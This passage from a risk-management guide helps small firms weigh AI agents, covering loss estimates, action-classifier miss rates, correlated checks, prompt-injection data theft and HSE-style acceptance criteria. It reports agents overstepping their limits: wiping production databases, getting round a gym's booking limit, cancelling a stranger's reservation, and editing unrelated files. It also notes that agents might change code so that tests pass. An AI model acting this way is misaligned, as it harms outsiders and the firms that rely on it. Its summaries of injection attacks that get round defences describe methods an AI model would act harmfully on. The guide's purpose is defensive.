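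| Miss rate of the classifier | 17% | Anthropic's test on real overeager actions |
| Misses the firm can't undo | 1 in 10 | Invented |
| Cost of each of those | £30,000 | Invented |

A miss that the firm can't undo is a serious event. It still costs a substantial amount of money after the firm has restored what it can, perhaps because the agent emailed every customer or wiped a week of orders that weren't backed up. At £1,250 per developer per week, £30,000 pays for about three weeks of the whole team's time.

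With these inputs, the agents attempt something damaging 7.7 times a year. The classifier misses 17% of these attempts, or about 1.3 a year, and a tenth of the missed attempts are serious. That gives 0.13 serious events a year, or about one every eight years.

The chance that any one task leads to a serious event is 1/2,000 × 0.17 × 0.1, or about one in 118,000. Over 15,360 tasks, the formula for repeated attempts gives a 12% chance of at least one serious event in a year.

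The expected loss is the average yearly loss over many identical years, which here is 0.13 × £30,000, or about £3,900. The firm would lose nothing in about 88 years out of 100, and £30,000 or more in each of the other 12. The average is still useful for comparing costs. A safeguard that halved the number of serious events would save about £2,000 a year on average, so the firm could reasonably pay £1,000 a year for it.

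### Which input to measure first

Doubling any of the inputs doubles the expected loss, so none matters more than the others in the arithmetic. But some are much less certain. Anthropic's small sample fits a miss rate from about 9% to 30%, a factor of three. The attempt rate could plausibly be ten times lower than assumed or four times higher:

| Assumed attempt rate | Damaging attempts a year | Serious events a year | Chance of at least one | Expected loss |
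| :- | -: | -: | -: | -: |
| 1 in 20,000 | 0.77 | 0.013 | 1.3% | £390 |
| 1 in 2,000 | 7.7 | 0.13 | 12% | £3,900 |
| 1 in 500 | 31 | 0.52 | 41% | £16,000 |

The share of misses that the firm can't undo is also very uncertain. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used Claude to classify about a million tool calls, and 0.8% appeared irreversible. But nearly all of those calls were harmless, and damaging actions are probably harder to undo than average. *Don’t Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* found that, in reports with a known outcome, 40% of the losses were unrecoverable and another 29% took substantial effort to repair. The 40% figure is probably too high for ordinary work, because people seldom write about a file they restored in a minute. At 40%, the invented firm would have 0.52 serious events a year, as many as with the highest attempt rate in the table.

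The attempt rate is still the best input to measure first because it depends heavily on the firm's own systems and the agents produce evidence about it every week, whereas irreversible losses are too rare to count. In *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) rebuilt 96 reported incidents as 108 offline tests and ran agents based on five models through them. The agents caused the reported harm in 18% to 33% of runs, depending on the model, but in at most 1% of runs after the researchers removed the hazard identified in the incident report. Differences between the tests explained 75% of the variation in how often harm occurred, compared with 2% for differences between the models.

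Those five models were fairly similar, so the 2% doesn't mean that the choice of model is unimportant. Gray Swan's cheating rates differ far more across a wider range of models. But the 75% is a good reason not to use another firm's attempt rate. In one of the tests, based on an incident at the coding company Replit, the project's test program used the live database, and running it wiped 1,206 production records. The agents did this in about half the runs. If the invented firm had one project like that and gave agents a hundred tasks on it each year, they could make about fifty damaging attempts on that project alone.

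The firm can start by reviewing the actions its classifier blocks. With the assumed inputs, the classifier would correctly block about six damaging actions a year, or one every seven or eight weeks. If the developers instead find one such action a week among the blocked ones, the agents are attempting about 58 damaging actions a year, including those the classifier misses, and the firm should expect about one serious event a year.

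Somebody has to read the blocked actions, because a count of them includes false alarms. Anthropic reports that the classifier blocks something in about 10% of sessions at the payroll company Gusto, and presents this as evidence that the classifier is useful. But the classifier also wrongly blocks about 0.4% of harmless calls, which gives a session with 25 checked calls about a 10% chance of at least one false alarm. The blocks at Gusto could therefore, in principle, all be false alarms.

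Four weeks without a damaging attempt would prove little. The invented firm runs 1,280 tasks in that time, so the rule of three would only suggest a rate below about one in 430 tasks, and even the highest rate in the table would still be possible. Milder problems are more frequent, so the firm can learn about them sooner, but it has to decide beforehand what to count. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a test of coding agents, the agents changed unrelated files in up to 21.5% of file-management tasks. That is 430 times the assumed rate of damaging attempts, but many of those changes would do a firm no harm.

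The 17% also leaves out edits inside the project folder, which Claude Code's classifier doesn't check. If a third of the damaging attempts were such edits, 45% of all attempts would get through. Serious events would rise by less, because version control makes many of these edits easy to reverse.

### A loss larger than the reserves

Assume one serious event in ten also destroys the backups and costs £400,000, because the firm has to rebuild its clients' systems and some clients leave. The firm then has a 1.3% chance each year of a loss that its £150,000 in reserves can't cover. Over ten years, the chance is 12%.

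The expected loss rises to about £8,700 a year, of which £5,200 comes from the severe case. A single severe event could close the firm in the first year, even though its reserves would cover 17 years of losses at the average rate.

Published costs of cyber incidents vary widely, partly because of the same gap between common and rare losses. In the *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026) from DSIT, the UK's technology department, the median cost businesses gave for their most disruptive breach was £0, and 95% of answers from firms with fewer than 50 staff were about £4,000 or less. Computer Weekly (2026) cites an average of £195,000 from other government research. According to the IT supplier Ingeniotech's *Cost of a Cyber Attack 2026*, that average covers firms of all sizes but only attacks that cost at least £500. IBM's *More Than One in Five Malicious UK Breaches are AI Generated*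 (2026) puts the average UK data breach at £3.13 million.

An owner could use these sources to justify almost any figure. None of them is specifically about AI agents, and DSIT warns that its survey is too small to reliably measure rare, very expensive incidents. The owner can better estimate the loss from the firm's own accounts, by working out how long the firm could operate without the database, what rebuilding would cost, and which clients would leave.

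The share of serious events that also destroy the backups is easier to judge, because the owner can inspect the backups. One in ten may be too low if the agent can reach a key that deletes them, but the share should be far smaller if no such key exists. A Claude Code agent once deleted the production database of DataTalks.Club, an online-course provider, but Amazon's cloud service restored it within 24 hours. TechRepublic's *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* reports that the company's owner, Grigorev, then added more backups in more places, daily restore tests and protection against deletion, but changed nothing about the agent.

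Suppose the invented firm moves a copy of its backups to where no agent can reach it, and this cuts the severe share from one in ten to one in a hundred. The share would not fall to zero, because the copy could be faulty or out of date.

| | Agent can delete the backups | Agent can't delete one copy |
| :- | -: | -: |
| Serious events a year | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Yearly chance of ruin | 1.3% | 0.13% |
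| Expected loss | £8,700 | £4,400 |

Moving the backups halves the average loss and cuts the chance of ruin by a factor of ten. Halving the classifier's miss rate would also halve the average loss but would leave a 0.65% chance of ruin. The table probably understates the benefit of better backups, because they would also let the firm undo more of the misses.

### Client data stolen through prompt injection

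Backups don't help if an attacker steals client data, so the firm needs to estimate that risk separately. The number of tasks is a poor basis for this estimate because an attacker decides how often to try.

This estimate assumes that the agents read ten texts a year, such as web pages and bug reports, that contain a stranger's hidden instructions. Each has a 0.5% chance of getting past the model and all the checks, which is within the range of recent published results. In one in five sessions, the agent can both read client data and send it out. The expected number of thefts is therefore 10 × 0.005 × 0.2, or 0.01 a year. If a theft costs £200,000 in legal advice and lost clients, the expected loss is £2,000 a year. But a single theft would ruin the firm, because £200,000 is more than its reserves.

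Together, the two scenarios give a yearly chance of ruin of about 2.3%. Moving the backups reduces this to 1.1%, nearly all of it from stolen data, so further work on backups would achieve very little. The firm would do better to keep client data out of sessions that read strangers' text. If only one session in fifty had both, the chance of a theft would fall by a factor of ten, however often attackers tried.

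The number of attacks is the weakest assumption here. A firm that nobody targets might meet one planted text a year, which gives a 0.1% chance of theft. If a determined attacker plants 200, the chance is 18%. Such an attacker can also find ways to get around checks that work well against a fixed attack. Wang and colleagues tested defences such as allowlists and spending caps, and harm occurred in 26 of 730 runs. After they altered some of the attacks to avoid these defences, harm occurred in 98 of 352. The two groups aren't an exact match because some attacks were left unchanged, but the increase is still large.

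### When two checks fail on the same cases

A firm that is unhappy with a 17% miss rate may add a second check. The second check helps less if it tends to miss the same actions as the first.

Suppose two checks each miss 10 out of 100 dangerous actions. If their failures are independent, the second check misses one of the ten that the first let through, so 1% get past both. If both checks miss the same ten actions, all ten get through. For the invented firm, a second check with a 17% miss rate could cut serious events from 0.13 a year to 0.022 or not reduce them at all, depending on whether it misses the same actions as the first.

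In Anthropic's study of 1,053 testers, people were less likely to block a dangerous command if the company's classifier had also missed it. The testers blocked 14.6% of the commands that the classifier blocked, but only 6 of the 116 that it missed, or 5%. If the two had been independent, the testers would have blocked about 16 of those 116. A gap that large would arise by chance in only about one in 200 such studies. Some dangerous commands were probably hard for both the testers and the classifier to detect. Adding these testers as a second check would have reduced the misses from 116 to 110.

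Using another company's model as the second check may not solve the problem. In tests by Wang and colleagues, five models from four companies all caused harm in the same 18 of 108 rebuilt incidents. On average, each model caused harm in at most 46% of the incidents, so if they had failed independently, all five would have failed together in only about two. The models were tested as agents, not as checkers, but a model that overlooks a hazard in its own work will probably overlook it in another agent's.

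Checks also tend to fail together when they have the same incomplete information. Wu and colleagues tested five approval systems that judge an action from text such as the command itself. With these systems, between 14.8% and 18.8% of tasks on one benchmark ended in harm, compared with 19.7% with no approval. Their own system also gives the approver a report of what the command did to the files, and 6.7% of tasks ended in harm. A third or fourth system that reads the same text would probably help much less than one that also uses this report.

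Wang and colleagues tested a similar difference with a tool that changed after the user approved it. Harm occurred in 15 of 16 runs when the approval depended on the tool's name, and in none of 16 when the software checked before each use that a digital fingerprint of the tool's description still matched the approved version. The check worked because nobody had to recognise the change as dangerous.

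An unplugged backup drive is a good second safeguard for the same reason. A classifier may misclassify a deletion as one the user agreed to, and somebody may forget to swap the drive, but neither failure makes the other more likely. PocketOS's backups lacked this independence because they were on the same volume as the database. A firm can look for such links by checking whether a single key, setting or forgetful person could disable any two of its safeguards.

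Serious events can also depend on each other. If a faulty script caused three of them before anyone noticed, the firm would still average 0.13 events a year, but they would come in groups of three. The chance of a bad year would fall from 12% to about 4%, but each bad year would cost £90,000, so the expected loss would stay the same.

### Why incident counts give no rate

Counts of real incidents don't remove the need for guesses in the estimate. Cyera collected 7,246 public records from September 2023 to May 2026 and verified 344 cases in which agents caused damage at businesses, 188 of them without an outside attacker. Nobody knows how many tasks agents ran in that period or what share of the damage became public, so the 188 cases can't be turned into a rate.

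If agents ran a billion tasks and every damaging case became public, Cyera's count would mean that about one task in five million caused damage. If only one damaging case in a thousand became public, the rate would be about one in 5,000. The count fits both rates equally well. Cyera expects companies to report few leaks and misused permissions, because many companies never notice them or prefer to keep them quiet.

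The count is also uncertain. Cyera describes the 188 in one place as cases without an outside attacker and in another as cases involving production systems, and its category counts add up to 218. Cyera also reported that some of PocketOS's data was permanently lost, a month after Railway had recovered the data. Errors like these are common in such collections. When Wang and colleagues checked 253 reports against more detailed sources, they corrected 76.

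An increase in reports doesn't show that agents have become more dangerous. Cyera found 27 cases from January to November 2025 and a steep rise from December. Wang and colleagues found 63 usable incidents from 2025 and 136 from the first ten months of 2026. Many more people were using agents by then, and journalists had begun to look for such stories.

Surveys of companies have a similar problem, because a company that ran ten tasks counts the same as one that ran ten million. The Paypers reports on a survey of 418 IT and security professionals, paid for by the security company Token Security. Among organisations that had had an incident with an agent, 61% reported exposed data and 35% reported financial losses. None reported an incident without material business impact, whereas the median breach in DSIT's data cost nothing, so respondents may have counted only incidents that did noticeable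 harm.

Incident collections help a small firm choose which scenarios to estimate. Of the 72 incidents in which Wang and colleagues found real-world harm, 62 had no attacker, 32 involved lost data, and the most common cause was an action on the wrong target. Accidental deletion is therefore a sensible first scenario. Only two of the 72 were prompt injections, but that is weak evidence that data theft by this route is rare, because a firm may never discover that someone has copied its client list.

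### Rough ranges

The invented firm's first expected loss is more accurately stated as "about £4,000, but possibly a tenth of that or four times as much" than as the £3,916.80 a spreadsheet would give. The exact figure is too precise because other reasonable attempt rates would change it to £390 or £16,000.

Even that range reflects uncertainty in only one input. Suppose the miss rate could also be from 9% to 30%, and the share of misses the firm can't undo from 2% to 40%. The estimate would then run from one serious event in about 700 years, with every input at its lowest, to nearly four a year, with every input at its highest. The inputs are unlikely to all be at the same extreme, so the realistic range is narrower. A computer can draw thousands of random values for each input and produce a smooth curve of possible losses, but somebody would still have to guess the input ranges.

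If the firm only calls the risk "low", one partner may take that to mean once in ten years and another once in a thousand years, and they might never discover that they disagree. With numbers, they can see that they disagree about the attempt rate, for example, and check the log. For a small firm, it is enough to give low, middle and high values for each input, note where each came from, and round the results to one or two significant figures.

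A rough range is often enough to make a decision. Suppose keeping a backup out of the agents' reach costs £300 a year in drives and time. By making the severe case rarer, it would save about £430 a year on average at the lowest attempt rate in the table, £4,300 at the middle rate and £17,000 at the highest. The backup is worth having at all three rates, so the firm needn't wait for a better estimate.

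A monitoring service that costs £3,000 a year and halves the number of serious events is a harder choice. Once the firm has moved its backups, the service would save about £220, £2,200 or £8,800 a year at the same three rates. Judged on average losses alone, it pays for itself only at the highest rate, so the firm should spend a few months reviewing blocked actions before buying the service.

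## Deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable

Average losses can tell a firm whether a £3,000 monitoring service pays for itself, but not whether the firm should give the agent the task at all. An owner who looks only at averages might accept a task that could close the firm, or one whose mistakes would fall on people who never agreed to it. It is safer to work through five questions in this order:

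1. Could the firm survive the worst credible loss?
2. Would people outside the firm bear any of it?
3. Could the firm undo it?
4. Is there a cheap way to reduce the risk further?
5. Is the benefit greater than the risk that remains?

If the firm couldn't survive the worst loss, the owner should reduce the agent's access until it could, or leave the task to people. Tasks that could harm outsiders or cause irreversible harm need much stronger protection, though these risks don't always rule a task out. The owner should consider the benefit last, because saved hours can't make up for a loss that closes the firm.

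### Unacceptable, tolerable and broadly acceptable risk

Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), reasons about physical dangers in much the same way. Its *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001) sorts risks into three regions. HSE rules out an activity with an unacceptable risk, whatever its benefits, unless the risk can be reduced or there are exceptional reasons to keep the activity. A broadly acceptable risk is so small, or so easy to control, that people treat it as trivial. Tolerable risks lie between these, and people put up with them for benefits such as jobs or cheaper goods.

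Tolerating a risk requires assessing it properly, choosing controls to match, keeping the remaining risk as low as reasonably practicable, and reviewing it from time to time.

HSE gives rough boundaries for risks of death. The upper limit is a chance of 1 in 1,000 a year for a worker and 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public, and a risk below about 1 in a million a year is broadly acceptable. HSE has no figures for deleted files or stolen client lists, because it wrote the scheme to protect people's lives and health. A small firm therefore has to set its own limits. A loss that would close the firm is clearly unacceptable, and having to redo half a morning's work is broadly acceptable. Most tasks an owner would want to give an agent carry a risk somewhere between the two.

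The scheme is still useful for a decision about agents. HSE's limit for the public is ten times stricter than its limit for workers, a good precedent for protecting customers more carefully than the firm itself. HSE also holds that some consequences are too extreme to risk, however unlikely they are, a conclusion that comparing average costs and benefits would never produce. In 2025 HSE said it was moving the scheme to web pages and did not intend to change its principles.

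### The worst credible loss

When too little is known to calculate a risk, HSE builds credible scenarios. These range from the most likely worst case to the worst case possible, depending on how uncertain the risk is. The failure rates for AI agents are very uncertain, so an owner should choose scenarios closer to the worst case possible.

For prompt injection, David C suggests asking what would happen if an attacker had direct access to the agent's tools. If the agent can read the client folder and send email, the worst case is that a stranger gets a copy of the folder. For the agent's own mistakes, the owner can assume that it deletes or overwrites everything it has permission to change.

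The owner should then compare the cost with the money the firm could find within a few weeks, such as cash and an agreed overdraft. The owner should also consider how long the disruption would last, because a firm with £50,000 in the bank may survive a £30,000 repair bill but not a month in which it can't take orders.

If every conceivable scenario counted as "credible", no task would ever pass. One workable rule is to exclude scenarios in which two independent safeguards fail at once, such as an agent deleting the database in the same week that the unplugged backup drive breaks. This rule is a matter of judgement, and an owner with forty employees might want a stricter one than an owner who works alone.

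The invented software firm with £150,000 in reserves would fail this test even after moving its backups, because a theft of client data would cost it £200,000 and ruin it. To pass, it would also have to keep client data out of sessions that read text from strangers.

### A stranger removed from a waiting list

In April 2026, a Melbourne man asked an AI agent to book his gym classes, and it got round the gym's booking limit and reserved classes months ahead (Tidy, 2026, *AI agent hacks gym to get its user a spot in pilates class*). He was using OpenClaw, a program that lets people give tasks to an agent through WhatsApp, with Claude Opus 4.6 as the model.

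He then asked whether it could move him up the waiting list for a full class. The agent found that the booking system didn't check who was cancelling a reservation. It tested this by cancelling the reservation of the person at the top of the list, and told its user that he had moved from fourth place to third. When he asked it to put the other person back, it couldn't. He then had it write a report on the flaw.

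The story, which ABC News broke on 10 August, rests on the man's own account. He has since deleted his blog post and declined to speak to the BBC. Information Age's *AI agent hacks gym to book workout* notes that he works for a company that sells AI products, which made many readers sceptical. It also reports that Peter Steinberger, who created OpenClaw, said the latest models from the top companies would usually refuse to do this. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) published a warning the day after ABC's story, but the warning relied on ABC's reporting, so it doesn't confirm the details. The flaw is common in web services, so the account is at least plausible.

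If the man had estimated his own expected loss beforehand, he would have put it close to zero. The loss fell on a stranger, who gained nothing from the agent and had no chance to object. Losing a place in a pilates class is a small harm, but according to Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026), billions of agents could soon be acting for people, each able to exploit loopholes like this one.

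Narrow permissions would probably not have prevented the cancellation. The agent seems to have needed only an ordinary customer's access, because the gym's system let any customer cancel anyone's place. An agent can therefore harm whatever other organisations have failed to protect, and a firm can't inspect their systems to find out how much is exposed.

A small firm could cause similar harm by asking an agent to get the earliest delivery slot or to chase late payers. Before assigning such a task, the owner should list who might lose out and consider whether they would agree to it if asked. If they probably wouldn't, a person should approve each action that affects them, or the agent should not be able to take it. The Australian Signals Directorate also recommends human review when an agent's actions may involve other users. Stating the limit in the request helps too. For example, the owner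 could tell the agent to use only the normal booking process and leave other people's bookings alone.

Some safeguards only move the risk to outsiders. A shop might stop its agent from paying false refund claims by having it reject every doubtful one, but then some honest customers would lose refunds they were owed. HSE's *HID's approach to ALARP decisions* says that when a measure transfers risk to other people, the added risk to them should count against its benefits.

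The waiting list case also shows why it is risky to assume that an action is reversible. The agent could remove a person but not restore them. The gym presumably could have restored them, but only if someone told it before the class. For each action an agent can take, the owner should know who can reverse it and how long they have to do so. If that is another company's support desk, the firm should treat the action as irreversible.

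### How much protection is enough

A risk the firm could survive may still be higher than it needs to be. HSE's test is whether the risk is "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* takes the meaning from a 1949 Court of Appeal judgment, Edwards v. National Coal Board. The owner must adopt a further measure unless the money, time and trouble it would take are grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. Spending £1 million would be grossly disproportionate if it spared five staff bruised knees, but not if it prevented an explosion that could kill 150 people.

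HSE's rule is stricter than an ordinary comparison of costs and benefits, because it can require a measure that costs more than it saves. The £3,000 monitoring service would save the invented software firm about £2,200 a year at the middle attempt rate, so by the ordinary comparison it isn't worth buying. But £3,000 is not grossly disproportionate to £2,200, so under HSE's rule the firm would probably have to buy it. HSE gives no formula for where gross disproportion begins, but says that a larger risk justifies a larger imbalance. A small firm could reasonably compromise by using the ordinary comparison for losses that only it would bear, and HSE's rule for losses that would fall on customers or other outsiders.

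In most cases HSE compares what a firm does with accepted good practice, without calculating anything. For a new technology without its own good practice, it expects firms to follow existing practice where it applies and then consider whether they can do more. Much of existing practice applies to agents. A separate account, a key that can't delete anything and a backup drive kept disconnected are all ordinary security measures, and very few firms could argue that they cost too much. Blocking a tool the task doesn't need takes a minute, so firms hardly ever have an excuse for leaving it on.

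The rule also limits the controls an owner has to add. HSE doesn't require every conceivable barrier, and a very high standard isn't reasonable for everyone just because a few organisations have adopted it. A five-person company, for example, doesn't need to copy Anthropic's custom network proxy. HSE also says that ALARP doesn't mean zero risk and that harm will sometimes happen anyway, which is one reason to have a recovery plan even for a task that has passed every test.

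### For and against adoption

An agent is worth having only if its benefit exceeds the expected loss, the subscription and the time people spend checking it. Suppose an agent that sorts a shop's email saves 20 minutes each working day, or 80 hours a year, worth £2,000 at £25 an hour. Five minutes of checking a day costs £500 and the subscription £240, leaving £1,260. If the agent can also send email, and the owner guesses a 2% chance each year of a leak costing £75,000, the expected loss is £1,500 and the shop is better off without the agent. If turning off sending cuts that chance to 0.2%, the expected loss falls to £150 and the agent is worth having.

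Advice on whether to use agents at all is divided. In May 2026 six national cyber agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US, including the Australian Signals Directorate, advised organisations to use them only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. The agencies argue that security practices and standards for agents are still immature, and that until these improve, organisations should assume that agents may behave unexpectedly and put resilience and reversibility ahead of efficiency. They also suggest looking for simpler solutions first, including dropping work of little value.

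Anthropic puts more weight on what a firm loses by holding back. A year earlier, it would have refused to give Claude enough access to take down one of its internal services. That access is now routine, and Anthropic says it makes its developers more productive. Anthropic argues that as agents become able to do the work of a person or even a team, firms lose more by not deploying them, until the case for adoption is much stronger than the case against, as long as the products can be made safe. The remaining engineering problem is to cap the damage an agent can do.

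Anthropic sells agents and gives no figure for the cost of not deploying them. It also has engineers who can restore a broken internal service, whereas a shop whose website goes down may have to wait for a contractor. But its argument has some merit. A firm that pays someone to retype invoices spends that money every week, while an agent may never cause a loss. Anthropic has also acted on the risk side of its argument. In April 2026 it held back a model, Claude Mythos Preview, because it judged the possible damage too great.

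The best-known sentence in the agencies' guidance limits agents to low-risk tasks, but the guidance also recommends human approval for high-impact actions and short-lived credentials for carrying them out. Neither would be necessary if agents never took such actions, so the sentence is probably best read as a limit on what agents should do unsupervised.

The agencies and Anthropic both accept that the model will sometimes fail and that limits outside it have to contain the damage. Both recommend narrow access and would object to giving an agent an administrator's key to save an afternoon of setting up accounts. They differ over important tasks where a firm could set such limits. The agencies would mostly leave these tasks to people, while Anthropic would set the limits and give the agent the work. For a small firm the difference is smaller than it looks, because the limits can make a task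 low-risk. For example, answering questions about stock from a read-only copy of the database is low-risk even though the database itself is critical.

Waiting is also a reasonable decision. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University that has written advice for small organisations, recommends checking whether the organisation has the money, skills and systems to support AI. It says that being unready is not a failure, and cites early research suggesting that small businesses which adopt AI later have substantial advantages. However, employees may use AI even if the firm waits. CSET cites a 2024 report from Microsoft and LinkedIn in which 75% of employees were already using AI at work, mostly without clear permission. The report predates today's agents, and much of the use was presumably of chatbots. An employee who installs an agent on an office laptop creates a risk that nobody has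 assessed, so an owner who decides to wait should still tell staff in writing what they may use.

### Who pays when an agent causes a loss

The firm using the agent usually bears the remaining risk, at least at first. In its safety guide for Cowork, Anthropic tells users that they remain responsible for everything Claude does on their behalf, including messages, purchases, changes to data and the actions of scheduled tasks that run while nobody is watching. Users are also responsible for obeying other websites' terms, which may restrict automated access.

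The firm's rights depend on the terms it accepted and the law where it operates, not on a help page. Software contracts commonly limit what the vendor has to pay, often to about a year's fees. A firm that spends £1,000 a year on subscriptions should assume it could recover little more than that, even if the product was at fault, unless its contract clearly provides otherwise.

Under the UK GDPR, a firm that decides how and why to use people's personal data is responsible for protecting it, and can't hand that responsibility to the vendor. A breach includes accidental loss, alteration or destruction as well as theft, so an agent that wipes a customer list can cause one without any attacker. The firm has to report a breach to the Information Commissioner's Office within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, where feasible, unless the breach is unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk.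 If the risk is high, it also has to tell the people affected without undue delay. The firm will need reliable logs to work out so quickly what an agent read and where it sent it.

Firms that handle personal data for clients must also tell the client about a breach without undue delay, and get the client's authorisation before passing the data to another processor. Using an agent that runs on a vendor's servers may well count as passing data to another processor, so connecting it to a client's files could break the contract even if no data breach occurs. The owner should read the confidentiality and data clauses in the firm's largest contracts first, because losing those clients would hurt most.

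Insurance may not cover the remaining losses. Some insurers have begun to exclude losses caused by AI from business policies, and the wording varies. A cyber policy may also cover only attacks, which would not include an agent deleting the order database with its own valid login. The owner can ask the insurer or broker for a written answer on whether the policy covers that case, and whether it covers an agent emailing one customer's details to another. Until the answers arrive, the firm should assume it would have to pay for both itself.

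### Decisions for five common tasks

These decisions are for a small firm that holds ordinary customer records. A clinic or a law practice would need to be stricter. The table assumes that nobody has restricted the agent's access for the task.

| Task | Worst credible loss | Decision |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Drafting tests | Running the tests damages live data | Accept, away from live systems |
| Updating dependencies | A malicious package steals keys or breaks the website | Accept, with a person approving the result |
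| Changing a production database | Every record since the last usable backup | The agent drafts the change and a person applies it |
| Sorting email | A stranger gets the whole mailbox | Accept for reading and sorting only |
| Making payments | The account balance, or the payment limit if there is one | The agent prepares payments and a person makes them |

Drafting tests is the easiest of the five to accept. The agent should work on a separate copy of the code, with invented data and no production keys, and the owner should check which database the tests connect to. The main remaining risk is then that a weak test lets a fault through. A programmer should read the tests, and the agent shouldn't be able to change the program just to make them pass. Under these conditions, the risk is broadly acceptable.

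Dependencies are the packages of other people's code that a program relies on. Updating them is tedious, and neglecting it leaves known security flaws in place, so an agent that does it can reduce the firm's risk overall. But installing a package can run its code, and an attacker may have tampered with the new version. The agent should install updates in a sandbox that holds no secrets and can reach only the official package source. It should then propose the update as a pull request and save the list of old versions so that the firm can go back. Waiting a week before adopting a new version gives others time to discover a malicious one, although an urgent security fix shouldn't wait. If the firm has no useful tests and nobody who can review the change, it should ask its contractor to approve the update.

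An agent should not hold a key that lets it change the structure of a production database or delete its records. It can write a change, explain it and try it on a test copy. A person who understands the change then makes a fresh backup and applies the change, preferably when few customers are using the system. Narrow write access can be acceptable for routine updates. For example, an agent could adjust stock levels through a service that accepts only a product code and a quantity within set limits. Its worst mistake would be a wrong stock figure, which the firm can correct by counting the items on the shelves.

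Even an agent that only sorts email can put other accounts at risk. Password-reset links and login codes arrive by email, so an attacker who can make the agent reveal new messages may be able to take over any account that uses that address. The agent should therefore work in a shared mailbox for orders or enquiries, and never in the one that receives the owner's security messages. It can read and label messages and save drafts, but it should not be able to send, forward or delete messages, or to use the web, a browser or other connectors in the same session. Moving old mail out of the mailbox is an easy way to limit how much an attacker could steal, for example to three months of correspondence instead of three years. If the messages are so sensitive that the firm can't accept any leak, David C would consider a language model unsuitable for the task.

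The joinery firm's arrangement for payments suits most small firms. The agent can match invoices to orders and prepare a list, but a person makes each payment, and the agent has no login that can approve one. The Australian Signals Directorate's example of the purchasing agent is a good reason for this separation.

If an agent reorders printer paper with a prepaid card that has £200 on it, the most it can spend is £200 of the firm's own money, which almost any firm could accept. The owner should still forbid subscriptions, because signing up to a yearly contract can leave the firm owing more than the card's limit.

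An owner who accepts one of these tasks can grant access gradually. The agencies recommend starting with little access and autonomy and adding more as evidence accumulates. For example, an email agent could spend its first two weeks labelling messages, and the owner would let it write drafts only if the labels were reliable.

### A one-page acceptance record

The agencies advise organisations to define in their policies who owns the risk of an agent. In a small firm, CSET expects this to fall to an existing leader who already has several other jobs, and it says the ownership still needs to be clear. One page for each task is enough. Here is an example for an invented garden centre with six staff:

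| Entry | What the owner wrote |
| :- | :- |
| Owner | Dana Reed, co-owner, who can disconnect the agent herself |
| Scope | Label messages in the orders mailbox and draft replies. Saves about 80 hours a year |
| Agent | Product, model version and approval mode, with the date she checked them |
| Limits | Can read, label and save drafts. Sending, forwarding, deleting, web access and all other connectors are off |
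| Worst case | A stranger copies three months of customers' names, addresses and orders. About £20,000, against £45,000 in cash |
| Outsiders | Customers. Dana decides within a day whether the firm must report a breach |
| Recovery | Disconnect the mailbox, revoke the login, save the logs. Nobody can recall leaked data. Steps are on paper in the office |
| Checks | Asked the agent to send a test message on 4 December, and it could not. Two people have practised disconnecting it |
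| Expiry date | 7 March 2027 |
| Accepted | Signature and date, 7 December 2026 |

The entries under "Limits" should describe settings the firm has switched on, because the agent may ignore instructions. The worst case should include at least a rough sum of money, so that the owner can compare it with the firm's cash. If Dana isn't willing to sign beside the £20,000, she can reduce the agent's access until she is.

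The expiry date is needed because people forget. If nobody signs again by 7 March, the agent loses its access. Where the service allows it, Dana can set the agent's login to expire that day, so that access ends even if she is on holiday. Three months is reasonable while vendors release new models every few weeks, but a task that touches nothing important could have six.

Some events should reopen the decision before the expiry date:

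- The vendor changes the model. This can happen automatically, so somebody should compare the version in use with the record each month. The owner should then repeat the checks on the page, since a newer model isn't always a safer one.
- Somebody adds a connector, extension or plugin, or an existing one gains new abilities, as the Microsoft 365 connector did.
- The agent gets a new permission. Clicking "don't ask again" counts, and so does connecting another folder.
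- There is an incident. The firm should include near misses, such as a blocked attempt to delete something, and serious reports from other users of the same product.

After an incident, the owner should switch the agent off before reviewing the record. When a model or connector is new, the firm can usually keep the task running with the old access while the owner reviews the change. If the vendor has already replaced the model and offers no way to go back, pausing the task for a day does little harm.

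A review can loosen the limits as well as tighten them. HSE accepts weaker controls when sound evidence shows that a danger is smaller than previously thought, as long as the remaining risk is still as low as reasonably practicable. If Dana finds in March that the garden centre's staff have rarely had to correct the agent's drafts, she might let it send order confirmations from a fixed template to the address already on the order. Sending is a new permission with a different worst case, so it needs a new signed page.
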